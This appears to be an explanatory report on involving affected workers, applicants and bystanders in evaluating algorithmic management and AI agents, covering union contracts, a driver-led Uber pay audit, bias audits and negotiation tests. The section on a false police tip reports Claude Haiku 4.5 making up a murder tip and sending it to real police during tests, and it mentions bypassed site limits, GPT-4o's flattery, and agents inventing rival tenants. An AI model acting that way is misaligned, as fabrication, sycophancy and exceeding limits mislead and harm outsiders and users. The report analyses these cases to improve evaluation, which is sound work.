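| Packers' role | What they do | What the evaluation measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Answer the company's survey | Output and satisfaction | Output up 8%, satisfaction unchanged |
| Consultant | Explain that the log counts a jammed conveyor as a pause | Share of recorded pauses that equipment caused | 40% |
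| Party to the decision | Agree with managers that exhaustion may rise by at most 3 points | Exhaustion, against that limit | Up 5 points, so the monitor has to change |
| Independent investigator | Pool their own logs and payslips | Unpaid time in the queue to leave the building | 11 minutes a shift |

A manager who saw only the top row would keep the monitor as it is. But giving packers more power doesn't always improve the measurement. A survey of randomly chosen packers estimates average exhaustion better than logs from volunteers do, so it makes sense to combine the roles.

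Workers who are a party to the decision usually act through a union or a works council, an elected body that represents a firm's staff. According to Cazes, Garnero and colleagues, some of these bodies only receive information, others are consulted, and others share the decision, which is called co-determination. The UC Berkeley Labor Center describes some early American union contracts that went further and let unions block a new technology.

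### Knowledge and entitlement

One argument for involving affected people is that some harms are obvious only to those who live with the system, and evaluators can't measure harms they haven't thought of. The other is that those who use a system to change people's working lives exercise power over them, and people are entitled to a say in how others use such power. On this second view, the packers should have a say even if they tell the evaluator nothing new.

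Both arguments have influenced the law. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) traces the recent growth of legal provisions for involving affected groups. It finds their origins partly in ideas about democracy, discrimination and the collective nature of privacy harms, and partly in design traditions that build technology with the people it will affect. Another, more managerial origin is risk regulation, where regulators use vague terms and leave organisations to work out the details. The resulting duties are often weak. Under a California draft of November 2024, for instance, a risk assessment "may" involve outside parties such as consumers or groups that represent them.

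Kaminski and Malgieri argue that lawmakers need to know why they want participation before they can design it well. An evaluator needs to know this too. If she wants to learn about harms, she can stop when new interviews reveal no new ones, and she can ask anyone who is good at spotting them, including former packers. If she is consulting packers because they are entitled to take part, she needs to ask the packers themselves or representatives they have chosen, and their answers must be able to change something.

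**Unrepresentative participants.** The packers who come to a meeting may mostly work the day shift, speak the manager's language and have secure contracts. This is a smaller problem for the argument from knowledge, because even an unrepresentative packer can reveal that the log records jams as pauses. A survey can then establish how common the problem is. But a small group can miss a harm entirely. If 5% of packers have experienced it, a random group of 15 has only a 54% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁵), and it takes 59 people to raise the chance to 95%. Unrepresentative participants are a bigger problem for the argument from entitlement, because people can't agree to anything on behalf of colleagues who didn't choose them. Elections help, though an elected council may still neglect agency workers who can't vote for it.

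Participants can also come to serve the organisation that consults them, a problem known as capture. A company might invite its three most agreeable packers and then cite their involvement as proof that the staff approve. Letting workers choose their own representatives and publishing the representatives' advice with the company's reply both make capture harder. Kaminski and Malgieri also want affected groups to have a right to contest a system already in use, with a real chance of changing its design or ending its use. Packers who were not consulted could then object.

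Cost is a weak objection to consulting workers when the operator is large. Fifteen packers who meet for two hours on full pay cost 30 hours of wages, which is little compared with the cost of monitoring a whole warehouse. The objection is stronger for a small shop that has bought rota software, where the stakes may justify only a conversation with the staff.

The last common objection, that these systems are too complex for the people they affect, is mainly a reason to pay for an expert to help them. A packer can describe how the software affects her shift without understanding how it works, but she may need help to judge whether a proposed fix would work. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, points to Germany's Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021, which gives workers' representatives the right to bring in outside technical experts.

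### Whether participants find harms that experts miss

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) studied how 251 students at two European universities, most of them in science and technology subjects, identified harms from AI bias. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two short scenarios about a biased AI system in hiring or medical diagnosis and chose up to two harms from a list for each. The scenarios covered five types of bias and asked about four parties, which in hiring were an applicant, marginalised groups of applicants, the system's developer and the company.

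Respondents most often chose the loss of an opportunity as the harm to applicants. This harm appeared in 72% of answers when the company had tested its system on unbalanced data. For marginalised groups, respondents tended to choose demeaning treatment and stereotyping. These answers are sensible, but each scenario had only about 16 responses on average, so small differences between scenarios are not reliable.

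The students chose from a list taken from an existing expert classification, so they could not have found a harm that experts had missed. Tantalaki and colleagues had also removed the classification's category of harms to society as a whole, and they combined the students' answers with ChatGPT's. Some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence, which suggests that they didn't fully understand the list. *ECHO* is useful evidence of which known harms seem plausible to lay people. An evaluator who wants to discover new harms should ask an open question before showing anyone a list.

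The way people are prompted also affects which harms they name. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared participants who received no story with others who read one or discussed one interactively. Without a story, 79% of the harms people named fell into three of 17 types: damage to health, loss of a service and loss of privacy. Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over more types, was 2.3 without a story, 2.9 with a story alone and 3.7 with discussion. Those values are equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types. A good story can also make an unlikely harm seem plausible, so a wider range of answers isn't necessarily more accurate.

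*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) provides more direct evidence from what people wrote about AI on Reddit. Some described grief after a company discontinued their AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent in any expert classification the researchers reviewed. The comments also revealed four kinds of privacy harm where an MIT classification has only one category. But people rarely mentioned environmental damage or the concentration of power, which are hard to link to a particular product from one person's experience.

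Experts and affected people therefore seem to miss different things. A packer will notice at once that the monitor penalises her for a jammed conveyor, but she is unlikely to notice that some groups of workers across 20 warehouses get slightly more warnings than others.

### Consultation in three German firms

Finding a harm doesn't help workers much if the employer won't pay to fix it. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), an OECD working paper, tested whether consultation could produce a design that suits both workers and employers. Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system. The experiment altered the simulation in ways that affected productivity, which matters to the firm, and job quality, which matters to workers.

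Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on a version that they believed kept the productivity gains while improving workers' jobs.

This is encouraging evidence that the two sides can compromise when they have a concrete system to discuss. It doesn't establish that a factory using the agreed design would produce as much as one using the original. If the original raised output by 10% and the compromise by 7%, managers might reasonably say that the compromise preserved the gains, although a production trial would show a loss of three percentage points. People who have just negotiated a compromise also have some reason to think well of it, and their pay doesn't depend on whether the simulation is right.

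A firm could check this with a randomised trial of both versions on its production lines. Milanez calls for research with more participants, sectors and countries. Research in countries without works councils would be especially informative, because German managers are used to negotiating with these councils.

### What American union members report

In January and February 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,634 American union members about contract terms on automated management and surveillance. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) reports the results in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*. The following figures cover the 985 members who remembered when their union last negotiated its contract.

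| The contract requires the employer to… | Members who reported this |
|---|---|
| notify workers before introducing a tool | 21% |
| explain how it will use the data | 17% |
| let workers dispute decisions based on the data | 17% |
| limit what data it collects | 15% |
| give workers access to the data | 13% |
| let workers correct the data | 12% |

Among all 1,634 members, 38% reported at least one such term, about 20% said their contract had none, and 42% didn't know. If those who said yes or no were right, the true share with such a term is between 38% and 80%. The survey is therefore better evidence of what members know about their contracts than of what the contracts contain.

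About half of union members (49%) agreed that they understood how electronic and automated tracking affected their job. Fewer (38%) agreed that they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology, and 34% disagreed. Members who reported a contract term scored 0.55 points higher for understanding and 0.75 points higher for input on a five-point scale, after adjustment for their union, sector and personal characteristics.

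Hertel-Fernandez cautions that this doesn't show cause and effect. Members who are active in their union probably know more about their contract and also feel more influential, whatever the contract contains. Cazes and colleagues note that research can also make unions look less effective than they are, because poor working conditions can lead people to join them.

Notice of data collection was associated with workers feeling they had more influence, but limits on data collection were not. Yet a packer may benefit more from a rule that stops her employer from recording her toilet breaks than from a letter telling her they will be recorded. A feeling of influence, like satisfaction, is therefore a weak measure of how well workers are protected.

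Contract protections also don't closely match need. Workers in retail and manufacturing reported above-average monitoring, but union members in those sectors were among the least likely to report a protective contract term.

### Drivers who audited Uber

Workers may be able to investigate an employer even if they can't negotiate with it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Uber carried out with British drivers. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in Britain, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. The drivers wanted to know how this had affected their income.

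The audit worked as follows.

1. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that represents gig workers, to request their data from Uber. Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them.
2. Uber's response for each driver typically contained 40 to 45 files. The researchers wrote software to clean and join them, and removed names and other direct identifiers before the wider analysis.
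3. At a workshop, 15 drivers discussed early graphs and helped decide what the audit should measure.
4. The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

The drivers' most important contribution was probably to the definition of working time. Uber counts the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger and carrying one. An employment tribunal had also counted the time drivers spend waiting for a job. Drivers at the workshop called the graph based on the tribunal's definition "the real line".

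| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition of working time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Both rows cover the same drivers and payments, before costs such as fuel and insurance. An evaluator who accepted the company's definition would have found a small decline and missed the extra unpaid waiting.

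The median share of the fare that Uber kept rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half, although the average looked unchanged at 25%, as the company had said. Hourly pay fell for 93 of the 114 drivers with data for the whole of both years and rose for the other 21.

The audit can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed and no comparison group kept the old prices. The 258 drivers were volunteers out of about 100,000 in the UK, and people with complaints may have been more likely to join. The data lacked passenger fares for about a year, and the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times because Uber supplied no trip number.

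Such audits also take a lot of work. Binns and colleagues write that obtaining the data often requires complaints to regulators and legal representation, and that the project would have been impossible without Worker Info Exchange's long effort to organise drivers. Someone must then store years of sensitive records safely.

*FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that labour organisers in the United States used to pool records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Passengers paid an average of $24.71 per ride, of which drivers earned $13.60 in base pay, with another $2.82 in tips. According to Binns and colleagues, the project influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride. Forty-five drivers are too few to represent the industry, but their records were enough for lawmakers to see what information drivers lacked.

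### What applicants can do

Rejected applicants have no shared workplace where they can discuss their experiences, and a bank's union represents people who already work there. Its members may prefer a hiring screen that favours applicants like themselves. An evaluator who wants applicants' views therefore has to find them separately, for instance through a public employment service. It makes sense to pay applicants for taking part and to include people the bank rejected, who have the least reason to help the bank.

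Applicants can also investigate, as Kyle Behm did with his father's help when he applied to six more companies after failing a personality test. One person's rejections can't show how a test treats a whole group, but pooled data requests could. Binns and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, a German campaign that used such requests to look for bias in a widely used credit score. Like job applicants, the people being scored did not share an employer.

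The main difficulty is that the people who take part may not be representative. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a bank, and its screen recommends half of each. A campaign about sex discrimination then asks applicants to share their results. If 20% of rejected women respond but only 10% of all other applicants do, the campaign will have data on 50 men, 25 of them recommended, and 75 women, 25 of them recommended. The selection rates will appear to be 50% for men and 33% for women, an impact ratio of 0.67, although the screen recommended both at the same rate.

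Signing people up before they apply would avoid much of this bias. A university careers office could ask 300 final-year students to agree to request their data from every employer that rejects or hires them, so that hiring decisions don't influence who joins. Some students would still drop out, and the findings would apply only to graduates. Evaluators can use even a biased pool to answer narrower questions, such as whether a score relied on a false record or whether several employers reused the same test result.

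Applicants first need to know that a system has scored them. In *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International proposes that companies keep a public register of the algorithms they use to manage workers, including those that affect who gets work, and explain in plain language how much each input matters. The proposal is aimed at gig platforms but includes candidates among the register's intended readers. An applicant could use the register to decide which employers to send a data request. Where applicants have no right to their data, campaigners could still use it to choose which employers to test with matched applications.

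## AI assistants and agents that affect people outside the conversation

Nobody has a list of the people a general-purpose assistant affects, because its tasks vary from complaining to a user's neighbour to negotiating with a plumber. By contrast, a bank that buys software to screen job applicants knows that the software will affect those applicants, and can count them. Agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers, can affect people before their user has read any of the output.

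A *bystander* is someone affected by an AI system that is working for another person, when nobody is using the system to judge or manage the bystander. A job applicant scored by a hiring screen is an affected person but not a bystander, because the screen is used to judge the applicant.

| Task | User | Bystander | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a rent | Landlord | Tenant | Quick answers at any hour | A higher rent |
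| Summarise a week's messages | Manager | Colleague who wrote some of them | Credit for an idea the manager had missed | Blame for someone else's mistake |
| Write a report on a local company | Investor | Stranger who shares a director's name | None | A false accusation |

A tenant who deals with a landlord's agent is a bystander, even if they exchange dozens of messages, because the agent works for the landlord. Whether someone counts as a bystander depends on how the system is used, not on which product it is. If a manager asks an assistant which of her staff to dismiss, she is using it to judge them, so they are no longer bystanders. Tenants are not bystanders either when a property company uses an agent to set 5,000 rents. An auditor could examine that company's records, but could learn little from a single landlord's chat history about how the agent treats tenants in general. To study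 bystanders, an evaluator usually has to invent realistic tasks, include an outsider in each one and record what happens to them.

### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Judging by the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), two of the Spec's five values apply fairly directly to bystanders. Harm minimisation includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". The version published a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) already aimed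 to prevent serious harm "to users or others".

The Spec also sets out whose instructions count. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The tenant has no authority to instruct the model, so his protection depends on OpenAI's boundaries and the model's judgement.

It is hard to tell from general values what a model should do when those values conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new text similar in practice to the old and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. An obvious case involving a bystander would be a landlord who asks her AI agent for a forged reference. It is harder to decide whether the agent should mention damp in the bedroom to a tenant who doesn't ask.

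Models also don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged. OpenAI traced the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are an even worse guide to how a model treats bystanders, because only users can give them. A tenant, for example, can't rate the work of a landlord's AI agent.

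### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page.

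ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They didn't prohibit submitting forms, so this run might have passed a test of whether the model obeyed the letter of its instructions or a test of whether it completed a task. An evaluator would have needed other information to see the effect on outsiders.

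| What to record | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| What left the test | A message to a real police department |
| Whether it was true | The model had made it up |
| Whom it could affect | Detectives, the victim's family and anyone the police might have questioned |
| What the recipient did | The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators |
| How long the developer took to notice | 72 days, until 28 September |
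| How long it then took to tell the recipient | 9 days, until 7 October |

Only the police could provide the information in the fourth row. Evaluators who study effects on outsiders sometimes have to ask them, but must first notice that something reached them. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right about the tip's effect on the investigation, but partly because of the spam filter. If models sent 1,000 such tips and filters stopped 95% of them, 50 would still reach detectives. At two hours each, those tips would waste 100 hours, in addition to any distress they caused families or people wrongly questioned. A developer should therefore report both the harm that occurred and the harm the same action could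 plausibly cause elsewhere.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from the tests. An evaluator can still give the model a copy of a police site, collect its submissions in a dummy inbox, and ask people who handle real tips what they would have done with each one. A dummy inbox can't reproduce everything that happens at a real police department, but software tests shouldn't involve real murder cases.

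### Other people's information

An assistant that reads its user's email also reads what other people have written to the user. Information that is harmless in one setting can cause harm in another, so a privacy test has to vary who receives the information.

Suppose an employee has told her manager that she is having cancer treatment. In one task, the manager asks the assistant to tell a client why a report is late, and the tester checks whether the message mentions her illness. In another, the manager asks it to arrange her sick pay with the personnel office, which needs to know that she is on sick leave, though perhaps not her diagnosis. The tester should therefore record how much detail the assistant passes on, as well as whether it mentions her illness.

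Invented results for two assistants show why it helps to include both kinds of task.

| | Reveals a detail that the recipient shouldn't have | Passes on a detail that the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 12 of 100 tasks | 95 of 100 tasks |
| Assistant B | 2 of 100 tasks | 30 of 100 tasks |

A test that measured only leaks would favour Assistant B, but the colleague is also harmed if an assistant withholds so much information that her sick pay never arrives.

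It makes sense to watch the assistant do the task instead of asking whether it would share the information. A model might answer that medical details are private and still mention them to the client because the real reason is a convincing excuse.

Summaries need a separate check for accuracy about each person. An assistant that correctly reports 49 of 50 points from a week's messages is 98% accurate, but its one error could be blaming the wrong colleague for a missed deadline. A tester can plant statements by different people in the messages and count how often the summary credits or blames the wrong person.

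### Stereotypes in everyday decisions

Audits of language models have often examined consequential decisions such as scoring résumés, but personal agents also make small choices about shopping, travel and childcare. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes in such choices and then asked the public which ones mattered.

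The audit worked as follows.

1. The researchers took 268 activities from a US survey of how people spend their days and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology, which made 804 pairings.
2. For each pairing, the language model GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse.
3. The model then played 20 different characters from each group and chose an option for each character.
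4. The researchers measured the gap between the group that chose an option most often and the group that chose it least often. They kept scenarios with a statistically significant gap, and could replace a scenario that failed up to three times.
5. After removing scenarios that hinted at the group in question or made little sense, they had 506 cases.
6. In 8,010 comparisons, 500 American adults looked at two cases, drawn from a balanced set of 306, and chose which one more urgently needed a review for bias.

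In one case, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while all characters in the other ideological groups did. Across 20 cases that offered a choice between formal and informal communication, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal option 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. In almost half of all cases, every character in at least one group made the same choice.

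The 506 cases don't measure how common such bias is, because the researchers kept searching until they found gaps. But chance alone can't explain most of them. With four attempts at each pairing and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 149 of the 804 pairings would produce a significant gap even if the model had no stereotypes (1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%). The researchers reran the 306 cases on two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups came out in the same order in more than 92% of them.

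The characters in this audit mostly stand for an agent's user, so the audit is only indirect evidence about bystanders, though some of the choices affect other people, such as the feverish child. Simulations can also affect outsiders. Alexander and colleagues imagine a city that cuts its online outreach to conservative residents because simulated conservatives all preferred paper forms. Those residents would be bystanders because the planners are the model's users.

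An evaluator could adapt the matched-application test to measure bias against bystanders more directly, by having a landlord's AI agent negotiate rents with tenants named Peter and Anna.

The public's choices were not much help in deciding what to fix first. People who compared the same two cases agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Their combined choices gave some cases clearly higher priority, especially those with higher stakes and those where a whole group acted alike. But people tended to overlook stereotypes they believed. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it "definitely fits".

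Cases about gender identity got the lowest priority overall, although the model repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as keen to avoid others. In one case, ranked 276th of 306, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. Participants' sympathy may have made this portrayal seem more believable, and a majority vote is a poor way to find harms to a small group. Alexander and colleagues recommend including the communities concerned and recording dissenting views.

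### Fair advantage in a negotiation

A landlord's agent would be useless to the landlord if it always protected the tenant's interests. Any negotiator seeks terms the other side would rather not give, so a loss to someone other than the user can't by itself show that a model has misbehaved. This is a reason to measure what happens to the tenant more carefully rather than ignore it.

Suppose the landlord would accept any rent above £900 a month and the tenant would pay up to £1,100. The tester gives these limits to many pairs of people, decides at random who gets an agent, and finds the following average rents.

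| | Tenant negotiates alone | Tenant has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord negotiates alone | £1,000 | £960 |
| Landlord has an agent | £1,040 | £1,000 |

A vendor that measured only the agent's effect on landlords would report a gain of £40 a month. The tenant pays all of it, so the gain is displacement, as when one applicant gains at another's expense. If both sides use agents, the rent returns to £1,000 and each side is worse off by the price of its software.

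Agents could also make both sides better off, for instance by finding out that the tenant would gladly sign a two-year lease, which would save the landlord the cost of an empty flat. Or they could bargain so hard that the tenant walks away from a deal that would have suited both of them. The tester should therefore record the rent, the other terms and the share of negotiations that fail.

Whether the extra £40 is fair depends largely on how the agent got it. One useful test is whether its tactic would still have worked if the tenant had known the truth. Researching local rents and patiently asking for £1,040 passes this test, but inventing a rival tenant fails because it works only if the tenant believes it. A tester can check for such inventions by comparing the agent's factual claims with the information it was given.

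Bluffing is harder to classify. If the agent says that the landlord won't go below £1,040, the claim is false and works only if the tenant believes it. Yet many people expect negotiators to exaggerate their limits and discount what they say, whereas few would expect them to invent a rival. It makes sense to count bluffs and invented rivals separately, so that people who disagree about bluffing can still use the results.

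An agent's honesty doesn't always protect the tenant. The agent might learn about his divorce from a message that a mutual friend sent the landlord in confidence, and use it to judge how desperate he is. This would be unfair even if the agent told him. He might also have only a week to find a home and accept a rent of £1,100 from an agent that never lied to him. A human landlord could drive the same bargain, but some would relent after meeting him. To find out whether agents relent less often, a tester can give some of the tenants an urgent need for a home and compare the rents they pay to human landlords and to agents.

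The case for letting a model pursue its user's advantage is strongest when the other person can refuse. A tenant can turn down a bad offer, even if his alternatives are poor. But someone wrongly accused of fraud in a report has no chance to refuse, and may find out about the report only when a bank turns him down for a loan.
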